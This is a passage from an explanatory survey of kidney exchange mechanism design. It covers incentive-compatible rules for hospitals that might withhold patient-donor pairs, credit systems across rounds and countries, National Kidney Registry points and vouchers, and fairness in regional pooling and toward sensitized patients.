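Even when a programme guarantees each hospital as many transplants as it could arrange alone, a hospital may do better by withholding some of its pairs. Ashlagi and Roth credit the proof of this to unpublished notes that Roth, Sönmez and Ünver wrote in 2007.

### Seven pairs in a line

Suppose each pair can swap only with its neighbours in this line, where the letters show which hospital has which pair:

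```
hospital   A      B      B      A      A      A      B
pair       1 ---- 2 ---- 3 ---- 4 ---- 5 ---- 6 ---- 7
```

At most three swaps are possible, and a maximum matching leaves out one pair. That pair is always odd-numbered, because leaving out an even-numbered pair would split the line into two pieces with an odd number of pairs each, and each piece would also leave a pair out. Hospital A gets three transplants for its four patients if pair 1 or 5 is left out, and hospital B gets two for its three if pair 3 or 7 is left out.

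If the programme leaves out one of A's pairs, A can withhold pairs 5 and 6 and swap them in-house. The programme then has only 1–2–3–4 and the isolated pair 7, and to get two swaps it must match 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. All four of A's patients get a kidney. If the programme leaves out one of B's pairs instead, B can withhold pairs 2 and 3 and swap them in-house. To get two swaps, the programme must then match 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, and all three of B's patients get a kidney.

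A lottery doesn't solve the problem. The hospitals have seven patients and at most six can get a kidney, so at least one hospital expects fewer transplants than it has patients. That hospital can guarantee all its patients a transplant by withholding patients from the programme, which then has only one maximum matching to choose.

A strategy-proof rule must therefore carry out fewer swaps than possible in some pools. The usual measure of this loss is the approximation ratio, the largest possible number of transplants divided by the number a rule guarantees in the worst case. Suppose a rule without a lottery leaves out one of A's pairs on the full line. If it carried out both possible swaps on the shorter line 1–2–3–4, A would gain by withholding. It can therefore carry out at most one, so its ratio is at least 2. The same argument works if the rule leaves out one of B's pairs instead.

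If the rule uses a lottery, at least one hospital must average at least half a transplant fewer than it has patients. If that hospital is A, the rule can carry out both swaps on the shorter line at most three quarters of the time. It then averages at most 1.75 swaps instead of two, a ratio of at least 8/7.

### Splitting the hospitals into two sides

The rule in *Mix and Match*, by Itai Ashlagi, Felix Fischer, Ian Kash and Ariel Procaccia, gives up some transplants to make full disclosure every hospital's best choice.

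1. Toss a coin for each hospital to put it on one of two sides.
2. Allow swaps only inside a hospital or between hospitals on opposite sides.
3. Consider the sets of swaps that include as many internal swaps as possible for every hospital, and choose the largest. A fixed order of hospitals breaks ties.

In the seven-pair example, if the coins put A and B on opposite sides, the rule must swap B's pairs 2 and 3 and include one internal swap for A. Swapping 4 with 5 leaves pair 6 free to swap with 7, for a total of three swaps. If A and B are on the same side, the rule allows only the two internal swaps. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 2.5 swaps.

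Withholding pairs 5 and 6 no longer helps hospital A. The rule would still match pair 2 with pair 3, leaving pairs 1 and 4 without partners, so A would get only the two transplants it arranged itself. If it registers all its pairs, it gets three transplants half the time and two otherwise.

The general proof compares the swaps made when a hospital registers all its pairs with those made when it withholds some. Wherever withholding eliminates an internal swap, the hospital loses two transplants and can gain at most two swaps with other hospitals. If the hospital has the same number of internal swaps either way, withholding doesn't help, because the rule chooses the largest set and the tie-breaking order is fixed.

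The limit of two extra swaps depends on the split. With three hospitals, a rule that only put internal swaps first would invite withholding, as a line of ten pairs shows:

```
hospital   B     C     A     B     B     B     B     A     C     B
pair       1 --- 2 --- 3 --- 4 --- 5 --- 6 --- 7 --- 8 --- 9 --- 10
```

Suppose ties go to A. If B registers all its pairs, the rule swaps 4 with 5 and 6 with 7, then 2 with 3 and 8 with 9 so that both of A's patients get a kidney, and B gets four transplants. If B withholds pairs 5 and 6, all remaining pairs can swap with a neighbour, and B gets six. Under the split, at least two of the hospitals share a side. If A and C do, pairs 2 and 3 can't swap, nor can 8 and 9, so B gets all six transplants without withholding any pairs. If B shares a side with A or C, withholding 5 and 6 leaves two of B's other pairs without partners.

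The rule has an approximation ratio of 2 because its two sources of loss overlap. The coin tosses rule out each swap between hospitals half the time. An internal swap can block two swaps between hospitals, but those two would have yielded only one swap on average, which is what the internal swap provides.

This guarantee requires the coin tosses when there are more than two hospitals. With a fixed split, the only possible swap might be between two hospitals on the same side, and the rule would arrange no swaps. The four researchers conjecture that no strategy-proof rule without a lottery can guarantee any fixed share of the maximum for three or more hospitals.

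They also simulated pools with realistic blood types and antibodies, and compared their rule with what happens when hospitals match what they can in-house and register the rest. The table gives the average number of transplants.

| Hospitals | Pairs per hospital | Largest possible total | Mix and Match | Hospitals withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 39.7 | 38.8 | 37.3 |
| 2 | 200 | 200.5 | 194.7 | 189.0 |
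| 10 | 10 | 41.1 | 33.2 | 37.9 |
| 10 | 30 | 146.1 | 124.9 | 133.6 |
| 30 | 10 | 145.6 | 122.8 | 136.0 |

With two hospitals, the rule produces more transplants than the withholding it is meant to prevent, which could be useful if two exchange programmes merged, but with ten or more it produces fewer. The researchers caution against concluding that strategy-proof rules are undesirable with more than two hospitals, because the withholding they simulated is not an equilibrium, meaning some hospital could do better by behaving differently. Still, these figures give a programme with many hospitals little reason to adopt the rule.

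Dropping the ban on swaps within a side helps a lot. In simulations, the rule without the ban stayed within about 5% of the maximum number of transplants and produced 1–5% more than withholding did, but it is no longer strategy-proof. With ten hospitals of 30 pairs each, a hospital could gain by withholding in 22% of the simulated pools, compared with 72% under a rule that simply maximized transplants.

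### A better lottery for two hospitals

*An improved 2-agent kidney exchange mechanism* (Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and Procaccia, 2015) lowered the ratio to 3/2 for two hospitals. Its rule scores each internal swap as 1 and each swap between the hospitals as 1/2, then finds the sets of swaps with the highest total. If several sets tie, it chooses with equal probability between one with the most swaps and one with the fewest.

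On the seven-pair line, the best set matches 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 6 with 7. It scores 2.5 and gives each hospital three transplants. If A withholds pairs 5 and 6, two sets tie with a score of 1 on the line 1–2–3–4. Swapping 2 with 3 gives A no transplants, while matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives A two. A therefore gets an average of one transplant from the programme and two in-house, for the same total of three.

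An earlier idea was to toss a coin between the Mix and Match rule for opposite sides and an ordinary maximum matching. Caragiannis and his co-authors showed that this doesn't always make full disclosure a hospital's best choice. Their example is a line of nine pairs, where hospital A has pairs 1, 4, 5, 7 and 8 and hospital B has the rest. If the maximum matching leaves out one of A's pairs, A expects four transplants but can raise that to 4.5 by withholding pairs 7 and 8. If the matching leaves out one of B's pairs, B expects 2.5 but can raise that to three by withholding pairs 2 and 3.

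The improved rule offers weaker protection against withholding than Mix and Match. If A knew that the coin would favour the larger set, it could withhold pairs 5 and 6 and get four transplants. Under Mix and Match, a hospital gains nothing by withholding, even if it knows how every coin will land. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that this stronger protection can mean fewer transplants, even with only two hospitals.

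| When full disclosure is best | May the rule leave two compatible pairs both unmatched? | Lowest ratio not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| On average | Yes | 5/4 |
| On average | No | 4/3 |
| However the coins land | Yes | 3/2 |
| However the coins land | No | 2 |

Their own rule belongs in the second row, so a rule for two hospitals may achieve a ratio as low as 4/3. For more hospitals, they suspect that 2 is the best possible ratio.

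### Rationing for hospitals with long lists

These ratios apply to the worst possible pool. If a programme's pool reflects the frequencies of blood types and antibodies in the population, it may lose far fewer transplants.

Toulis and Parkes (2014), in *Design and Analysis of Multi-Hospital Kidney Exchange Mechanisms Using Random Graphs*, began by asking what a hospital with many pairs gains from a shared pool. Such a hospital can usually match its overdemanded pairs with its own underdemanded ones, and its self-demanded pairs with each other. But if it has more A–B pairs than B–A pairs, or the reverse, it can't match the extra ones by itself. Because the two types are about equally common, the difference between their numbers grows with the square root of the number of pairs, like the gap between heads and tails in coin tosses. By their formula, a hospital with 25 pairs can arrange about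 ten transplants by itself and gains at most 3.7 from sharing. With 100 pairs it can arrange about 50 and gains at most 5.4.

Their rule, called xCM, therefore concentrates on sharing the pairs that a large hospital can't match itself.

1. Pool the self-demanded pairs of each blood type, and give each hospital at least as many transplants as it could arrange among its own.
2. Pool the A–B and B–A pairs, and ration partners for whichever type is in surplus.
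3. Match each hospital's overdemanded pairs with its own underdemanded pairs.
4. Pool whatever pairs remain.

Step 3 removes a hospital's strongest incentive to withhold pairs, because registering an A–O pair will normally benefit one of its own O–A patients.

The rationing in step 2 works in rounds. Suppose three hospitals have one, three and five A–B pairs that they can't match with B–A pairs of their own, and the other hospitals have six B–A pairs to spare. In each round, every hospital that still needs a partner gets one. The first hospital needs only one. The other two get two each, and a coin toss decides which of them gets the last partner, so each gets 2.5 on average.

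If partners were shared in proportion to need, a hospital could gain by hiding pairs. The hospital with five unmatched A–B pairs could withhold one of its B–A pairs, appear to need six partners, and get a larger share. It could then match the withheld pair with one of its own A–B pairs. Under rationing by rounds, its share stays at 2.5 partners even if it withholds the pair.

When the programme allows three-way exchanges, xCM also lets a B–O pair and an O–A pair from the same hospital together replace a B–A pair in an exchange with another hospital's A–B pair.

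Under xCM, full disclosure is a hospital's best choice only if the other hospitals also disclose everything and the lists are long enough for the expected matches to exist. If every patient had the same chance of reacting against a donor, four hospitals with about 25 to 30 pairs each would be enough. With a more realistic spread of antibodies, a hospital might need as many as 130 pairs. The median hospital in Agarwal and colleagues' study had only nine donors a year, so the assumption of long lists fits a regional consortium better than a typical hospital.

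### Extra lottery tickets for hospitals with short lists

Ashlagi and Roth designed their rule, the Bonus Mechanism, for the opposite case, in which many hospitals have few pairs each. They compare it to a frequent flyer programme. It rewards hospitals that register overdemanded pairs by giving their underdemanded patients a better chance of a match.

Suppose a hospital has one A–O pair and two O–A pairs, either of which could swap with the A–O pair. Other hospitals together have two A–O pairs and four O–A pairs. Guaranteeing the hospital a transplant for one of its O–A patients isn't enough to make it register all its pairs. It could register only its O–A pairs and, after the match, swap its A–O pair in-house with an unmatched O–A pair.

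The Bonus Mechanism reserves a place for one of the hospital's O–A patients and fills the other places by lottery. The hospital gets a ticket for each O–A pair it registers, including the one that already has a place. With three A–O pairs in the pool, two places remain and there are six tickets. The hospital's other O–A patient has a 60% chance of getting a place, because either of the hospital's two tickets can win it. The hospital therefore expects 2.6 transplants, compared with 2.53 if it withholds the A–O pair. Without the extra ticket, the second patient's chance would be 40%, and the hospital would expect more transplants by withholding the pair.

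Ashlagi and Roth proved that a hospital's gain from withholding pairs shrinks towards zero as the number of hospitals grows, provided none has too many pairs. In their simulations, this condition held at least for hospitals with up to 30 pairs. In large programmes, the rule reduces the number of transplants by about 1% of the pool, which is about the same reduction as from the guarantee alone.

Toulis and Parkes found a flaw in the incentive. The full mechanism divides the hospitals into two halves to make the proof work, and matches the overdemanded pairs of each half with the underdemanded pairs of the other. A hospital's A–O pair then adds a place for the other half's patients, while the place reserved for the hospital's own patient comes out of the places available to its own half. The reward for registering the pair therefore uses up a place the hospital could have won in the lottery.

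Suppose the other half supplies two places and the hospital's own half has six O–A pairs, two of them the hospital's. If the hospital registers all its pairs, it gets transplants for its A–O patient and one O–A patient, plus a one-in-three chance of the remaining place, for an average of 2.33 transplants. If it swaps its A–O pair with one O–A pair in-house and registers the other O–A pair, it gets two transplants and a 40% chance of a third, for an average of 2.4.

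In Ashlagi and Roth's simulations, hospitals never gained by withholding pairs. Toulis and Parkes, however, simulated six hospitals with 12 pairs each and found that a hospital that withheld pairs got 6.2 transplants instead of 5.7. With 24 hospitals of ten pairs each, the gain was still 0.2 transplants. They couldn't explain the discrepancy because Ashlagi and Roth's code was unavailable. Toulis and Parkes's worked example shows that a hospital can gain by withholding pairs, although both teams agree that the gain shrinks as more hospitals join.

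Toulis and Parkes also compared total transplants in pools of 72 pairs with a realistic spread of antibodies, divided among 4, 6 or 12 hospitals. The table gives the average share of the largest possible total.

| Rule | What hospitals do | Two-way swaps | Up to three-way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize transplants | Withhold | 95% | 89% |
| xCM | Register everything | 98% | 89% |
| Bonus Mechanism | Withhold | 79–86% | 67–79% |

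These pools are smaller than either theory requires, and having so few hospitals especially disadvantages the Bonus Mechanism. But the first two rows show that xCM also does poorly once the programme allows three-way exchanges, producing no more transplants than a rule that ignores hospitals' incentives.

### Joining chains between hospitals

Chains give hospitals another way to manipulate the match, besides withholding pairs beforehand. When one of its patients receives a kidney through a chain, a hospital can divert the chain by having that patient's donor give to another of its own patients.

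*Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model* (Blum and Gölz, 2021) starts with an example of how badly a hospital's interests can conflict with maximizing total transplants. In a version with 40 pairs, hospitals A and B have 20 each, and A also has an unattached donor who could start a chain through all 20 of its pairs. The donor could instead start a chain through ten of A's pairs and then all 20 of B's, which makes 30 transplants but only ten for A. Any rule must either give up ten transplants or leave A with a strong reason to use the donor only for its own pairs.

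They solve this by assuming that a few unexpected compatibilities occur at random between pairs at different hospitals. Suppose any donor at one hospital has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being compatible with any given patient at another. The last 100 donors of a chain inside A and the first 100 patients of a chain inside B make 10,000 possible matches, so about ten should be compatible. The chance that none is compatible is below one in 20,000. The programme can use one of the compatible matches to join the two chains, losing at most 200 pairs.

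In the simplest version of the mechanism, the programme picks chains within each hospital, based almost entirely on what that hospital has registered, and then joins them so that the hospitals alternate. Each hospital wants to register all its pairs because that gives it longer chains. The full version also removes nearly all the benefit of diverting a chain. As the pool grows, the result comes close to the longest chain that spends, on average, a minimum number of consecutive steps in each hospital it visits. It can't always match the longest possible chain, which might move between hospitals after every pair or two and break up chains that a hospital could have used itself.

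The result is far from practical use. The required number of consecutive steps depends on how fast several quantities grow, so it has no exact value for a given pool. Putting 1,000 pairs and a one-in-a-thousand chance into the formula gives about 4,000 steps, more than the number of pairs in the pool. Blum and Gölz mention one real chain that had reached 114 transplants by February 2021, and such chains usually pass through many hospitals.

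### How the rules compare

| Rule | Exchanges | When full disclosure is best | Transplants guaranteed | Main assumption | Simulated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix and Match | Two-way | Always | At least half the maximum, on average | None about the pool | 1–3% with two hospitals, 9–25% with four or more |
| Caragiannis and colleagues | Two-way | On average over the coin toss | At least two thirds of the maximum, on average | Only two hospitals | Not simulated |
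| xCM | Two-way or three-way | If the other hospitals disclose too | The maximum, if the assumption holds | Hospitals with long lists | About 2% (two-way) or 11% (three-way) |
| Bonus Mechanism | Two-way | Nearly, if there are many hospitals | About 1% of the pool short of the maximum | Many hospitals with short lists | 14–21% (two-way) if hospitals withhold |
| Blum and Gölz | One chain | Nearly, in very large pools | Nearly the longest chain with long enough stays in each hospital | Random links between hospitals | Not simulated |

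No programme appears to have adopted any of these rules. When Ashlagi and Roth wrote in 2014, most programmes maximized a weighted count of transplants among the pairs that hospitals had registered, with extra weight for children and patients who were hard to match. Some also gave extra weight to exchanges within one hospital. According to *Mix and Match*, they did this mainly to shorten the distance between donors and patients, and the weight was usually too small to make full disclosure worthwhile for hospitals.

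Hospitals might also find the rules hard to accept. Under Mix and Match, a surgeon might have to tell a patient that she can't have a compatible kidney because a coin toss put its donor's hospital on the same side as hers. The four researchers admit they may struggle to convince hospitals that such a refusal serves their patients.

Ashlagi and Roth suggest a simpler approach, in which a network requires its members to register either all their pairs or none. A hospital would then decide only whether to join, and the network could persuade it by guaranteeing as many transplants as the hospital could arrange alone. But such a rule would be as hard to enforce as a legal requirement to take part.

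## Credits for hospitals and countries that exchange repeatedly

When hospitals A and B share the seven-pair line, one of them has to leave a patient without a kidney, and that hospital can avoid the loss by withholding pairs. Single-round rules can remove this incentive only by arranging fewer transplants. But exchange programmes run repeatedly, so they can arrange the maximum number of transplants in every round and make up for a hospital's loss the next time they have a choice.

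Hajaj, Dickerson and colleagues (2015) worked out a rule of this kind in *Strategy-Proof and Efficient Kidney Exchange Using a Credit Mechanism*. Itai Ashlagi had suggested a frequent flyer scheme to them, and he and Roth also compare the Bonus Mechanism to one.

### A credit balance over two rounds

Each hospital's credit balance starts at zero. The programme knows k, the average number of pairs each hospital receives per round. Each round has three steps.

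1. The programme adds 4k credits to a hospital's balance for each pair it registers beyond k, or subtracts 4k for each pair short of k.
2. It works out the largest possible number of transplants and puts the hospitals in a random order.
3. It takes the hospitals one by one. Among matchings of the maximum size, it finds the most and the fewest transplants this hospital could get. A hospital with a balance of zero or more gets the most, and pays one credit for each transplant of the difference. A hospital with a negative balance gets the fewest, and earns the same number of credits. Each decision limits the matchings available for the next hospital.

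Suppose the seven-pair line comes up in two rounds running, with new patients the second time.

```
hospital   A      B      B      A      A      A      B
pair       1 ---- 2 ---- 3 ---- 4 ---- 5 ---- 6 ---- 7
```

Hospital A has its average of four pairs and hospital B has its average of three, so neither balance changes at registration if both are honest. If the random order puts B first in round 1, B's balance is zero, so it gets three transplants instead of two and loses one credit, leaving three transplants for A. In round 2, A's balance is 0 and B's is −1, and A gets four transplants whichever hospital comes first.

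If A withholds pairs 5 and 6 in round 1, it gets two transplants in-house and two from the programme. But it registered two pairs fewer than expected, so it loses 4 × 4 × 2, or 32 credits. In round 2, A's balance is negative and B's is zero, so A gets only three transplants.

| | A registers everything | A withholds pairs 5 and 6 in round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A's transplants in round 1 | 3 | 4 |
| A's transplants in round 2 | 4 | 3 |
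| Total | 7 | 7 |
| A's balance after round 2 | 0 or −1 | −32 or −31 |

After two rounds, A has gained nothing by withholding, and it is still in debt. Every two credits of debt eventually cost about one transplant. In a round where an honest A would have a balance of zero or more, it gets its best result and pays for it, while an indebted A gets its worst result and earns credits. If the two results differ by one transplant, the gap between the balances closes by two credits. On this reckoning, 32 credits cost A 16 transplants, for a gain of one. (The proof takes the choices left open by the other hospitals' balances to be the same in both cases.)

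The penalty is heavy because it has to cover the worst case. Hajaj and colleagues assume that a hospital never receives more than 2k pairs in a round, so hiding one pair can gain it at most 2k − 1 transplants, while the 4k credits it forfeits are worth 2k transplants.

Much smaller penalties can fail to stop hospitals from hiding pairs. Suppose a hospital that averages three pairs receives six, and two six-way cycles are possible. One contains five of its pairs and the other contains only its sixth. Both cycles need the same pair from another hospital, so only one can go ahead. If the hospital hides its sixth pair, it is sure to get five transplants. If it reports all six, it might get only one.

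### What the rule assumes, and when a hospital can lose

The argument works for cycles and chains of any length and needs no assumption about which donors are compatible with which patients. That is an advantage over xCM and the Bonus Mechanism, which depend on pools of a particular kind. Less realistically, Hajaj and colleagues assume that a pair is either matched in the round it arrives or never matched, whereas in practice patients can wait for months. They could not easily extend the rule to pairs that stay for later rounds, and left that to future research.

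The programme must also know the average number of pairs each hospital receives per round. If it assumes five for A when the true figure is four, A loses 20 credits every round even if it registers every pair, and falls into permanent debt. A hospital could lower an average based on its own registrations by withholding pairs. Hajaj and colleagues suggest that the national network could instead calculate the average from its records of the waiting list and past transplants.

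The credits also depend only on how many pairs a hospital submits. A hospital earns as much for an O–AB pair, which almost nobody can use, as for an A–O pair. Such credits are enough to deter hospitals from withholding pairs in the model, where they cannot influence which pairs arrive, but they give hospitals no particular reason to look for the pairs that help most.

Under this rule, taking part is individually rational only in the long run. Staying out amounts to hiding every pair in every round, and the credits make hiding pairs reduce a hospital's transplants over time. A hospital that joins therefore gets more transplants on average than it would alone, but it can get fewer in any one round. Suppose A has two pairs that can swap with each other, and one of them can also swap with a pair at B. If A's balance is negative, the programme chooses the swap with B, and A gets one transplant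 when it could have had two. A will get that transplant back later, but it will go to a different patient, because the one who missed out will have left the pool.

A variant of the credit system guarantees each hospital, in every round, at least as many transplants as it could arrange among the pairs it registers. Because of the credits, hospitals still do best by disclosing all their pairs, so the variant avoids the conflict that single-round rules cannot resolve. However, some rounds produce fewer transplants than the maximum possible.

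Hajaj and colleagues simulated both versions of the credit rule over 100 rounds, using data from the US national pilot and up to nine hospitals. They compared hospitals that reported all their pairs under the credit rule with hospitals that first matched the pairs they could in-house. The credit rule produced more transplants, and its advantage tended to grow as hospitals received more pairs. The two versions performed similarly. Because the simulation assumed that hospitals under the credit rule would report all their pairs, it measures the benefit of disclosure but doesn't test whether credits would lead real hospitals to disclose.

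### Points at the National Kidney Registry

The largest US programme already credits hospitals according to how useful their pairs are. According to Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes*, it gives positive credits for registering easy-to-match pairs and negative credits for hard-to-match ones. This is broadly in line with the proposal by Agarwal and colleagues to reward each registration based on the number of transplants it adds.

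The National Kidney Registry calls a hospital's balance its Center Liquidity Contribution. The Registry's *Quarterly Report* (2021) lists balances for 29 hospitals, from 15,880 points at Minnesota to −14,830 at Mount Sinai, with 15 below zero. Ten hospitals together received 422 match offers in 2020 because of their balances, and 141 transplants followed. Georgetown had 100 of the offers and 38 of the transplants.

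Chains have a separate account. Under the National Kidney Registry's *Member Center Requirements*, a hospital's balance of "Net Chains Started" must not fall below zero.

Credit values like these give a hospital a reason to submit its A–O pairs, whereas Hajaj and colleagues' rule does so only by punishing absence. Under these values, a hospital also loses credits whenever it registers a highly sensitized patient.

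### Rewards for couples who don't need an exchange

Compatible patient-donor pairs are the most useful recruits because many include a donor with blood type O. They can have a transplant without joining, so they need a reason to take part.

In *Incentivized Kidney Exchange* (2020), Sönmez, Ünver and Bumin Yenmez proposed a kind of insurance. A patient who joins an exchange despite having a compatible donor would get priority for a deceased donor's kidney if the transplant later failed. The reward involves no money and takes nothing from other patients when it is promised, but a patient who claims it moves ahead of others on the waiting list.

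The National Kidney Registry offers compatible couples a more immediate reward, a better kidney. According to its *Kidney Matching Tips*, about 95% of patients in these couples find a closely matched donor within one to three months. Donors and patients are matched on eplets, small patches on tissue proteins that antibodies can recognize. In the *NKR Report 2024 Q1* (2024), the Registry's founder, Garet Hil, credits compatible couples with bringing in more O donors and cutting the median wait for type O patients from 3.4 months to 2.5. This fits the theory, although Hil gives no comparison that would separate the couples' effect from other changes at the Registry.

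With a voucher, a donor gives a kidney now, and a patient the donor has named gets priority for one later. This suits, for instance, a grandfather who would be too old to donate by the time his grandchild needs a transplant. Incompatible pairs can use vouchers too, and the Registry ranks voucher holders above patients who are still waiting with their donors. Among donations made either for a voucher or by a pair still waiting for a match, the voucher share rose from 20% in 2018 to 35% in 2020. Outstanding vouchers grew from 392 in the third quarter of 2019 to 1,064 at the end of 2020.

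A voucher gives a patient priority for a kidney from a future donor. The Registry must honour that priority, but it can't promise a compatible kidney. At the start of 2021, 19 patients had been waiting more than a year because of their antibodies. Five of them held vouchers, including the patient who had waited longest, at 74 months. A patient in an ordinary pair who waits that long still has a donor to offer, while a voucher holder's donor has already given a kidney.

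### Target shares for countries

European programmes typically run a match every three months, and Benedek and his co-authors assume that hospitals there don't remove their easy pairs first. The problem for countries is then how to divide the gains from a shared pool so that none of them leaves. Xenia Klimentova and colleagues (2021) proposed a credit system for this.

1. Each round, a formula gives every country a fair share of the available transplants.
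2. The programme adds the country's credits from earlier rounds to get its target.
3. Among the maximum matchings, the programme picks the one closest to the targets.
4. The difference between a country's target and its actual transplants becomes its credit for the next round.

One common formula is the Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who also worked on trading cycles. It credits each country with the average number of transplants it adds when it joins the pool, taken over every possible order in which the countries could join one at a time.

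Benedek and colleagues give an example with three countries and two-way swaps. In round 1, the pool is a line of four pairs:

```
country    1      2      2      3
pair       p ---- q ---- r ---- s
```

Country 2 can arrange two transplants alone by swapping q with r. The other two countries can arrange none, even together. If all three countries take part, they can arrange four transplants by swapping p with q and r with s.

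| Order of joining | Added by country 1 | Added by country 2 | Added by country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 2/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 |

The only maximum matching gives the countries one, two and one transplants. Country 2 therefore carries forward a credit of 2/3, and the other two each owe 1/3.

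In round 2, each country has one new pair. Country 1's pair can swap with either of the others, but those two can't swap with each other. The fair shares are 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which give no reason to prefer country 2 or country 3. Adding the credits makes the targets 1, 1 and 0, so countries 1 and 2 swap, and all the balances return to zero.

The credit gives country 2 a reason to share its pairs. If the country had swapped q with r at home in round 1, it would have had the same two transplants but no claim in round 2.

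But a programme can't always provide the transplants it owes. If round 2 repeated forever, country 1 would be due 4/3 transplants per round but could never use more than one, because it has only one patient each time. Its unusable credit would grow by a third of a transplant every round. Under the nucleolus, another standard way to divide joint gains, country 1's fair share in round 2 would be both transplants, so its credit would grow by a whole transplant per round.

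### How close simulated programmes come to their targets

Klimentova and colleagues simulated four countries with exchanges of up to three pairs and compared two formulas. The benefit value gave slightly better balance. It gives each country what it could arrange alone, plus a share of the surplus that depends on how much the pool would lose without that country. In round 1 of the example, the benefit value gives the same shares as the Shapley value. A later three-country study by Péter Biró and others found smaller deviations with the Shapley value.

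Benedek and colleagues could simulate up to 15 countries because they allowed only two-way swaps, the only kind that French and Hungarian law permits. They built 100 artificial pools of about 2,000 pairs, divided each pool among the countries, and ran 24 quarterly rounds. Pairs left the pool after a year without a match. They measured imbalance as the sum of the gaps between each country's target and its actual number of transplants, divided by the total number of transplants.

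With equal-sized countries, picking any maximum matching without regard to targets gave an imbalance of more than 13.8%. Using credits and picking the maximum matching closest to the targets reduced this to 0.52% for 15 countries under the Shapley value, and the other formulas all kept it within 1.23%. The definition of "closest" did matter, since shrinking the largest gap, then the next largest, and so on cut the imbalance by up to 54% compared with shrinking only the largest. These methods did not noticeably reduce the number of transplants, because the programme chose only among maximum matchings. Credits never accumulated as they do in the repeated example.

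These figures show that the programme can hit its targets, whether or not the targets are good ones. Benedek and colleagues also report that pooling produced 2.86 times as many transplants as 15 countries working separately, but only 1.09 times as many as four. The pooled total was about 1,200 in both cases. The 15 countries achieved less separately because each had only about 133 of the 2,000 pairs, compared with 500 for each of the four. The case for joining is therefore strongest for small countries.

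Some of the same researchers then removed the limit on cycle length. In simulations with up to ten countries, Benedek, Biró and colleagues' *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes When Cycle Length Is Unbounded* (2023) found that unlimited cycles gave 46% more transplants on average than two-way swaps, while imbalance stayed below 1%. Some cycles were far too long to carry out, so the 46% gain is an upper bound on what longer exchanges could add.

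The weak point of credit systems is that participants may not report their pairs honestly. According to the survey *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025), Klimentova and colleagues' system assumes that participants are not strategic, whereas Hajaj and colleagues' credits are incentive compatible. If countries match their easy pairs at home first, as they often do in Europe, credits can divide only the gains from the remaining pairs.

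### Cross-border exchange in Europe

Austria and the Czech Republic carried out the first international exchange in 2016. Italy, Spain and Portugal began working together in 2018, and that August a Spanish pair exchanged kidneys with an Italian pair, according to *Game theoretical analysis of Kidney Exchange Programs* (2019). In 2019, Scandiatransplant, which shares deceased donors' organs among the Nordic countries, started a programme with Swedish and Danish hospitals. Norway has since joined.

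The European Union is now funding a wider effort. EURO-KEP's *European Kidney Paired Exchange Programme* (2025) sets out plans to build a shared matching platform, write guidelines on ethical, legal and logistical questions, and help countries without national programmes start them. The project also intends to run simulations and pilot exchanges, and to work out how a permanent programme would pay for itself and who would govern it.

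A shared platform will have to accommodate different national rules, such as the French and Hungarian limit on cycle length, which gives countries a new way to manipulate the match. Each country reports the limits on its part of an international cycle, and other countries can't easily check whether these are genuine. *Complexity and Manipulation of International Kidney Exchange Programmes with Country-Specific Parameters* (2025) gives an example in which a country gets two transplants instead of one by declaring that it can't take part in international exchanges.

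### When pooled waiting lists leave a region worse off

Regions face the same question over deceased donors' kidneys. The United States has replaced its fixed allocation regions with a system based on distance, and senators have complained about organs leaving the Midwest. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models what a region stands to gain or lose.

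In the model, pooling saves kidneys that would go to waste because no compatible patient is waiting nearby, which helps everybody. It also moves kidneys from regions with many donors to regions with many patients, which helps one region at another's expense. Okada proved that some pooled policy always makes every region better off, but the obvious policy may not.

In one example, region 1 receives five times as many organs as region 2, while region 2 has five times as many patients who would benefit greatly from a transplant. A pooled list that ranks patients only by benefit sends so many organs to region 2 that region 1 does much worse than it would alone. Okada instead proposes a single priority list with a lottery. Each lower-benefit patient who registers in region 1 has a 46% chance of being placed above region 2's high-benefit patients, which is just enough to give region 1 the average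 benefit it would have had alone.

A guarantee for the region is not a guarantee for everyone in it, as the chances of a transplant show.

| Patients | Separate lists | Pooled, with a guarantee for each region | Pooled, with a guarantee for each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1, high benefit | 40.0% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| Region 1, lower benefit | 26.5% | 16.7% | 26.5% |
| Region 2, high benefit | 3.9% | 11.4% | 10.4% |
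| Region 2, lower benefit | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Under the regional guarantee, the lower-benefit patients in region 1 lose more than a third of their chance so that others in their region can gain. Protecting every group separately prevents this but reduces the total benefit by 4.4%.

Okada also fitted the model roughly to 2023 data from the 11 US transplant regions. A single list that gave every patient the same chance of a transplant would produce 2.58% more transplants than separate lists, but patients in four regions would have a lower chance than before, by 34 percentage points in the region that lost most. A list designed with regional guarantees would produce the same increase and leave no region worse off. Okada treats these numbers as an illustration, because the model has one kind of kidney and gives every patient the same chance of being compatible with it.

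As with Hajaj and colleagues' credits, the guarantee holds only on average over time. A region gives up a kidney today, and the kidneys that make up for it arrive later and at random.

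## Fairness among patients who are easy and hard to match

Hospitals and regions can protect themselves by withholding pairs or staying out of a programme, but a highly sensitized patient has no other pairs to withhold and usually no better option. She can't force a programme to serve her, so whether she gets a kidney depends on how the programme's rule treats patients like her.

### A patient whom the maximum leaves out

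Suppose that patient 5 in the invented five-pair pool is highly sensitized and can accept only donor 4's kidney. The arrows that matter are these:

```
pair 1 <---> pair 2 -----> pair 4 <---> pair 3
                ^             |
                |             v
                +---------- pair 5
```

The maximum is still four transplants, from swapping pair 1 with pair 2 and pair 3 with pair 4. Patient 5 can receive a kidney only through the three-way cycle of pairs 4, 5 and 2, which gives three transplants. A rule that maximizes transplants will therefore leave her out every time this pool occurs.

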